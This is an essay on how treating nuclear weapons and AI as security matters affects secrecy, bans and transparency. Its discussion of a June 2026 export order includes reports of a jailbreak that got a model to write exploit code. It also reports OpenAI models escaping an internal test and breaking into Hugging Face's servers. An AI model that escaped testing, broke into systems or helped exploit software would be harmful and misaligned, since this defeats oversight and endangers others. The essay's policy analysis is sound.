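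*Technology, politics, and the secretization of nuclear knowledge* (2026) argues that history, more than the technology, explains why nuclear-armed states often have separate classifications and practices for nuclear information. In the United States, Congress could have relied on ordinary classification, but it chose stricter rules during a spy scare. The courts never settled whether those rules were constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

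Later governments undid a good deal of what Congress and the army had set up in the 1940s, though very unevenly.

| Arrangement | What happened to it | What drove or blocked the change |
|---|---|---|
| Government monopoly on reactors and their fuel | Congress let companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964 | Industry wanted to sell electricity, and Washington wanted to promote peaceful uses |
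| No sharing of weapons knowledge with allies | The United States and Britain signed a defence agreement in 1958 | Britain had built its own bombs, and Soviet satellites had alarmed Washington |
| The civilian commission | Congress abolished it in 1974 and split its work | Critics objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power |
| Restricted data | Still the law, although officials have released large parts of it | No strong constituency wanted repeal, and officials feared helping other countries to build bombs |
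| The weapons laboratories | Los Alamos is still open, along with two later ones | Staff, local politicians and the armed forces wanted to keep them |
| The bombs | About nine in 1946, 31,255 in 1967 and about 3,700 in 2023 | Rivalry drove the growth, and most of the cuts came as it eased |

The weapons laboratories best illustrate Leicht's point about budgets. In 1995, with the Soviet Union gone and the arsenal shrinking, an advisory panel led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, recommended moving most weapons design out of the Livermore laboratory. President Clinton wanted the laboratories' support for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and he kept all three laboratories. The number of warheads has fallen by almost 90 percent since 1967, but no weapons laboratory has closed.

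Secrecy eased somewhat more. In December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests, along with figures on plutonium production. She also promised to open the records of experiments in which government researchers had exposed people to radiation, some without their knowledge. Her department released many more documents over the next few years. She needed no new statute, because the law had always allowed officials to declassify restricted data. The Soviet threat had gone, and the department needed some public trust to clean up its contaminated sites.

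The opening was partial, and some of it was later reversed. Weapons designs stayed secret throughout. In 1998 Congress, worried that restricted data had been accidentally released among other records, ordered new checks before more files could be made public, and reviewers rechecked boxes already open at the National Archives. Attitudes hardened further in 1999 over allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Even so, historians can now read a great deal that would have been a serious crime to publish in 1950.

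### Ten attempts to protect everyone

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to the whole of humanity. He finished his dissertation at the University of Toronto shortly before he died in March 2023, and the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces its abstract. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on a subject presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. No world government can declare an emergency for everybody, so the great powers settle the outcome between them. Sears examined whether they agreed that the threat was real and that it took priority over their other concerns.

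He considered ten cases. Four went well or partly well: the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. Six did not: international control of atomic energy, the later campaign to ban nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI.

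Sears studied atomic energy, biological weapons and AI in depth. He found that the great powers could agree when they mainly framed the danger as a threat to humanity, but that when a national security framing prevailed, "fear of 'the Other'" outweighed fear of the common danger. He thought three conditions influenced which framing won: how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence each side's advocates had at home, and what leaders personally believed about the threat. All three were unfavourable to the humanity framing in 1946. The American monopoly on the bomb was bound to end, the scientists had less influence in Congress than the people worried about spies, and neither Truman nor Stalin put the common danger first.

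The ten cases are not really ten independent tests, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The AI case was also still unfinished. The scoring is open to dispute as well. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, since the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a vast scale, and suggests that the limits on anti-missile defences were a better example of agreement. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that no attempt on nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. Sears counted two of his nuclear cases as successes because the great powers agreed on something, although they kept their own arsenals.

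Another problem is that if failure means that states didn't do enough to remove the danger, then "failed macrosecuritization leaves humanity in danger" is true by definition. Whether the national framing causes the failure still has to be tested. The framing may often be a symptom, because leaders who have already decided that they need a weapon will naturally talk about national survival, and the successes on Sears's list mostly required the great powers to give up things they did not badly want. The ozone agreement also looks much like ordinary environmental regulation, with phase-out dates and substitute chemicals, so it is doubtful support for the idea that humanity needs emergency politics.

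### Locked in by its benefits

Sears mainly explains why the national framing prevails at the start. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on his work and examines why the bomb still exists eighty years later. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham almost certainly wrote it, since it closely matches his other research on nuclear deterrence and future generations.

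Part of the article's answer is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can change course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing course is hard. In 1945 many scientists and some politicians thought the bomb called for international control or even world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was obvious to almost everyone, armies, alliances and budgets already depended on the bomb.

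Perceived benefits also help explain why security treatment lasts. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but far more destructive if they do happen. Catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the risk on to the next. For this reason, Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, called deterrence a "front-loaded good". Surveys support part of the argument. Many Americans and Russians think that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do about it. In the *Introduction* to a book on how Britain has kept its nuclear weapons, Paul Beaumont notes that researchers have studied how to manage these weapons much more than how states maintain them, because keeping them seems so obviously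 useful.

Rabitz reaches a related conclusion about technology in general. Agreement is hardest when a technology is new, because nobody knows who will gain from it. This uncertainty shrinks with time, which should allow stronger rules, but by then lock-in has made states less able and less willing to depart from the rules they have.

These arguments are about the lock-in of a technology, whereas Leicht's is about the lock-in of its treatment as a security matter. One can happen without the other. If the 2026 article is right, AI could become very hard to restrain even without the Pentagon's involvement, because each step brings a benefit and the disaster always seems to lie further on. Many writers also hope that humanity has to get through the risk from AI only once and would then be safe, whereas nuclear deterrence has to work indefinitely. That hope fails if keeping AI systems under control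 is a continuing job, more like practising medicine than eradicating a single disease.

### The argument applied to AI

In the summer of 2024 Gideon Futerman, a writer on existential risk, used Sears's findings to criticise Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness". He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to everyone, and three referred to a race with China. Like Leicht after him, Futerman thought the essay could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and he objected in particular that it promoted the framing that had gone wrong before.

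Word counts measure little beyond emphasis. Futerman makes a better point about timing. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead and then, if necessary, use some of it for safety, perhaps by slowing down for several months at the critical moment. Building that lead would require a large national project with secrecy, money and a sense of rivalry. Using it for safety would require the same officials to stop thinking in terms of rivalry just when they were closest to winning, which is also when security treatment would be hardest to leave. The wartime bomb project is a discouraging precedent, since it continued after the German threat had faded. So is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians believed they were behind in a contest they were winning.

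Futerman also thought AI might be easier than the bomb in one way. In 1946 the United States would have had to give up a weapon it already had, but nobody yet has superintelligence, so under a deal both sides could forgo something instead of one side disarming. His critics pressed him on the circular definition, and he conceded that he had worded the point badly and that states might act effectively even where macrosecuritization had failed. They also asked what he would do if neither a common front nor a pause was available. He answered that he would turn to ordinary governance, meaning technical standards, testing and legal duties, though he expected a national framing to crowd it out.

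The analogy with the bomb is the weakest part of the case, because it overstates the difficulty of moving AI out of security framing in some ways and understates it in others. In 1945 a few fenced sites held nearly everything known about building a bomb, so a secrecy law could cover the subject almost completely. AI research has been largely public for decades, and many models are free to download, so a government could keep much less of it secret. However, AI has the private investors that Leicht pointed to, so the pressure to continue doesn't depend on defence budgets. The destruction of two cities showed what the bomb could do, while experts still disagree about whether and how AI could kill everyone. The sequencing problem of 1946 is the part of the analogy that best applies to AI, because it requires only two rivals who cannot check on each other.

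Asking for humanity to be protected, instead of the state, may also be unsafe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the logic of security stays the same when it moves from the state to the planet. Wæver stressed that this logic developed around the state. Transferring it to humanity may mean extending national security practices across the world, run by a global elite on behalf of the most powerful states. Somebody also has to decide who counts as humanity and what it wants, and governments have done a lot of violence in its name. Belfield quotes Sears admitting that his own work had glossed over differences between communities to create a single "humanity". Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics. These objections don't make the national framing any safer, but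 they mean that changing the referent object from the state to humanity would leave in place the secrecy and exceptional powers that make security treatment hard to leave.

### Do crisis powers ever shrink back?

The best-known general theory of why powers taken in a crisis last comes from the economist Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which follows the American government from the depression of the 1890s through the world wars and the Great Depression to the 1970s. Higgs argued that the government takes on new powers in a crisis and afterwards gives up only some of them. It keeps more power than it would otherwise have had, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. He called this a ratchet and explained it partly by ideology, because people who have lived with a power come to regard it as normal. He treated the 1890s as an exception, when the crisis added little to the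 government's reach because the leaders of the time did not believe in using government power that way.

The ratchet describes atomic secrecy fairly well, including the partial retreat of the 1990s. But people who look for lasting powers will tend to overlook the ones that ended. During the war, the Office of Censorship asked American newspapers and broadcasters to withhold military information. It stopped within a day or so of Japan's surrender in August 1945, even though the same government kept atomic knowledge secret. The press code had an obvious end point in the victory over Japan, and no new rival gave officials a reason to keep it.

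Security appeals can also fail after initially succeeding. Salter treats counter-terrorism programmes as the hard case for this because they are difficult to argue against. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, although parts of the research continued in secret elsewhere.

The limits on telephone surveillance are a clearer case of reversal. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in June 2013. Early the next year, the government's privacy oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the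 law had never authorised it. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November. The records stayed with the phone companies, and the NSA had to request them using specific search terms. The agency had stopped using this narrower system by early 2019, and Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

Nearly every mechanism of lock-in was weaker here than it had been for the bomb. A leak had ended the secrecy, so defenders could no longer tell critics that they did not know the facts. The legal power had an expiry date, which forced a vote. No large industry depended on the programme for income, and the phone companies did not want to defend it. No one thought a rival would gain if the United States stopped collecting its own citizens' call records. The oversight board's finding removed the remaining argument that the programme worked.

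The reversal did not spread far beyond that one programme. A separate law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, and its defenders could cite investigations it had helped. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024.

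## What security treatment does to bans and limits

People who want to ban or limit dangerous AI systems have reason to like security treatment, because it gives officials powers they can use within a day, without a vote or a hearing. But governments rarely use those powers against their own programmes. Both tendencies appeared in one week of June 2026. On 5 June President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that took two of the most capable models offline worldwide.

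### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

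Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

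From that moment Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everybody.

Lutnick had used export controls, the rules that require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. He did so through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found that this kind of letter was not new, but found no precedent for one this broad.

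Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation for items that might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a strange basis for the order, because the order also covered programmers in Canada.

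It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) never leave the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The government's best argument is probably that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

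*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. But to justify cutting off the whole model on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

### What officials knew

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it, and more than 80 security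 executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting the company's position.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether he had held other models to the same standard and what it would take to lift the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. The decision had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive, because the order was a kind of letter that does not need one.

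Kessler said such assessments happen at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see which assessment supported a worldwide ban. In late July, Rasser said the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had validated them.

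Export law also forced the government to define the danger as foreign. A jailbreak that helps people break into computers is as useful to an American criminal as to a Chinese military intelligence officer. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, the American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5. The company's foreign researchers would have lost it, and as Rozenshtein pointed out, some of them might have been needed to fix the fault. The order protected people from American misuse only because Anthropic could not comply with it as written.

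The power may still be justified. If Sacks was right about the flaw, waiting months for a hearing would have been reckless. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. But in June, nobody outside a small circle could tell whether this was such a case.

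### How long it lasted

The ban ended almost as abruptly as it began. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a set of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew all the controls in a post on X, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

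One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion, an American firm with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded the export control statute, and that the model and its answers were informational material, which another law shields from some government controls. Legion dropped the case once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

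The restriction lasted 18 days, and the claim of authority behind it survived because no judge ruled on it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. At least one other developer had already adjusted. On the day of the partial exemption, it released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. In practice this is close to a licensing system without published standards or a right of appeal.

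Ordinary law is much slower. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. But companies can read those prohibitions in advance, and no single official can cancel them with a social media post. What happened in June should therefore give little reassurance to anyone who wants a lasting ban on some kind of AI system. Rasser proposes a review agency set up by statute, with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by the companies it reviews. He thinks the existing arrangement is already a form of capture, since one company's unvalidated claims led to the shutdown of another's product.

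The Commerce Department can write general rules when it chooses. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule its Bureau of Industry and Security published in November, restricted exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on publication, with public comments to follow. It also formally removed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered model weights. The department had announced the end of that rule in May 2025 and never enforced it, but it remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

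### Exemptions for the state

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act exempts military and national security uses even from these bans, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. But if a government uses a military system for policing, the Act applies.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, has even broader exemptions. It does not cover national defence at all, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

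There are reasonable grounds for these exemptions. Neither organisation has authority over its members' defence, and without the exemptions many governments would have refused to sign, so the civilian rules might not exist. The laws of war and human rights law still bind armies and intelligence services, but they contain few rules on testing a model before use or recording how it fails. Outsiders also often cannot learn enough about a secret system to bring a case.

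The US government has also resisted limits set by a supplier. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from its supply chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked for reconsideration. The dispute also makes it harder to judge the motives behind the June order, which defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated.

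### How much risk is acceptable

Exempting the military from AI rules might do little harm if armed forces held their own systems to strict standards. But Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that enthusiasm for military AI is lowering those standards.

Khlaaf and West start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the wartime atomic bomb and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people, while in a democracy the public and its representatives decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. No legislature or international body has agreed on a comparable threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers and AI safety organisations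 have taken over the decision, using a supposed race with China and speculative claims about extinction to justify rapid military adoption. They say the industry has also borrowed terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a documented argument that a system meets a set standard, and stripped them of their meaning. Because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards, weaker safety standards for weapons could eventually weaken those for power grids.

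The history cited for this argument partly undermines it. Starr worked during a much more dangerous arms race, and the United States still developed strict limits for civilian reactors, so rivalry does not automatically make a country careless. The weapons plants support the argument better. They largely regulated themselves in secret and left contaminated sites that the Energy Department was still cleaning up in the 1990s.

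A defender of rapid adoption would add that people make deadly mistakes too, and that an army that waits for near-perfect systems may lose soldiers it could have saved. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test for rare disasters as well as average error, but it seems a weak reason to ignore the comparison with people if a system did lead to fewer mistaken strikes.

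In June, how much risk officials accepted seems to have depended largely on who would be using the model. They would not tolerate a flaw in a commercial product, even though Anthropic said weaker models shared it, yet a week earlier the president had told their own agencies to speed up. This suggests that security treatment does not raise or lower accepted risk across the board.

### Trading rules for speed

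*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a broader bargain in which a country gives up safety rules for everyone in the hope of beating a rival. Its author, the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, for example, the US House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though the moratorium never became law. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China.

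Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in an AI race, and argues that giving up safeguards to stay ahead would make sense only under three conditions. The lead would have to last, but the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Rules would have to slow companies down substantially, but research on environmental regulation has mostly found small effects on competitiveness, and some rules have prompted useful inventions. Finally, being ahead without safeguards would have to make the country safer. Abiri thinks it would make the country less safe, first by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then by spreading the means to make biological weapons, and in the long run by producing systems that nobody can control.

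The claim about the lead is the easiest to challenge. The figures come from a public website where users vote for the better of two answers, and two models with nearly the same score there can differ greatly in their ability to break into software. A lead of a few months might also matter a great deal if AI systems did much of the research during those months. Anthropic's June disclosures support both sides. It described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report.

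The evidence on regulation is less comforting than Abiri makes it sound, because it comes mostly from established industries and favours well-designed rules. A rule that delayed every release by six months would still set developers back six months. That is a reason to choose rules carefully, but little reason to abandon them altogether. Abiri's last point is the most persuasive because it holds whoever is ahead. If a foreign agency steals a model that can help make a pathogen, it matters little that the model was built in California.

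### A weapon the generals could spare

Security reasoning can also lead a government to give up a weapon. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would abandon biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence. His decision followed a National Security Council review that his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested.

Humanitarian feeling and public anger over chemical weapons played a part, but the military case for giving up biological weapons was strong by itself. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that he would use them to respond to a germ attack. Biological weapons are also fairly cheap, so American research risked showing poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass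 destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but Nixon overruled them. He did not give up tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The army destroyed its biological stocks over the next few years, and part of its main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory.

Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention relies on voluntary reports and has no formal inspections, and that a later attempt to add them failed.

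The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From 1973 much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

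The United States could benefit even if the Soviet Union did not comply, because it had concluded that the weapons were of little use to it. The case is therefore a poor guide to frontier models in general, which armed forces badly want. It is a better guide to some narrower limits. No army gains much from a chatbot that teaches amateurs to make pathogens. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this required neither leader to give up anything his generals were asking for.

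For 13 years, governments have met in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. Supporters of a landmine ban left the same forum in the 1990s for that reason. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for more talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

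On 21 November 2026 the Geneva conference finally agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until at least late 2028, both countries can keep developing and fielding these weapons under the general laws of war, with no international rules specific to autonomous weapons.

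## What security treatment does to transparency

Some of the secrecy around the June order against Anthropic was unavoidable, since anyone who read a full description of the jailbreak could carry it out. But the government also withheld the standards officials applied and the names of the organisations that got Mythos 5 back early, though neither would have helped an attacker much.

### How findings drop out of view

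Classification is the most formal way to restrict information. An authorised official decides that releasing the information would harm national security, and from then on only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Congress went furthest with atomic secrets, which are classified from the moment they are created. AI research is harder to classify because private companies do most of it and the First Amendment protects research papers as speech. An official who ordered a company to suppress its own findings might therefore have to defend the order in court.

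Other methods attract less scrutiny. For example, an agency can test a model under an agreement that limits what the testers may disclose. The standards agency NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

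An official can also ask a company to keep something quiet. Nobody can appeal a request, and if it came by telephone, there may be no document for a journalist or a congressional committee to demand. A company that hopes for government contracts or fears export controls has good reason to agree. Companies also withhold findings without being asked. They may be right to do so, but they can also cite security to withhold results that would embarrass them or help a competitor, and outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one.

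Each method shuts out different people.

| | The public | Outside researchers | Legislators | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Sees nothing, or only that a test took place | Need a clearance | Can get secret briefings but can't use them in open debate | Depend on what US officials choose to share, usually with close allies |
| Restricted evaluation | Sees whatever summary the tester or developer releases | Need a contract and a nondisclosure agreement | Can ask for results, but often don't know which tests took place | Need their own agreement with the developer |
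| Informal request | Usually doesn't know about the request | Find a gap in the literature without an explanation | May not know there is anything to ask about | Are in the same position as the public |
| Withholding by a firm | Sees what the firm publishes | Need an invitation from the firm | Can hold hearings or issue subpoenas | Often know less than the firm's home government |

### Executive Order 14409

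On 2 June 2026, President Trump combined classification and restricted evaluation in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its section on frontier models gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others from the defence department. NIST had a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST's director about the determination. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only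 "as appropriate".

Their second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure. The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days cover only the period before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait considerably longer.

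Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. As Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. Another clause denies everyone enforceable rights against the government under the order, so a hospital that failed to become a trusted partner could not use it to sue.

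The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public can't comment on them as it usually can on a federal standard. A foreign developer's own government may also not want it to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

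In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. Liu proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

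The research centres would probably catch some technical errors, but they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The defence department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them, and their reports on classified benchmarks would also be classified. Publishing the partner criteria would help outsiders more while giving up very little secrecy.

The NSA also has its own interest in the result. It protects government systems, but it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. An agency with a month's head start on a model that finds vulnerabilities may not want to report all of them, and outsiders could not tell if it withheld some.

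### Unclassified but secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and then declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, an official acknowledged that it was not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

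*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the document on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies could not scan or photograph it and afterwards had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

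Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, which people can download, and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. One person who knew the framework paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the government's review, the covered models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

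The final text also lacked a process for reporting incidents to the public. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence, and argues that outside evaluators can't know whether the official review tests for the same kind of failure. The comparison is fair, although OpenAI published voluntarily and could decide not to next time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The United States has no equivalent federal law,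 and Axios found that the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

Even legislators had to ask what the rules were. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials which standards and legal powers they were using, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how a company could appeal, and how they recorded model changes that officials had requested informally. The senators also used a national security argument. They wrote that if customers and allies could lose an American model at any moment for secret reasons, some would switch to Chinese models. So even people who accept that AI is a contest with China have a reason to favor openness.

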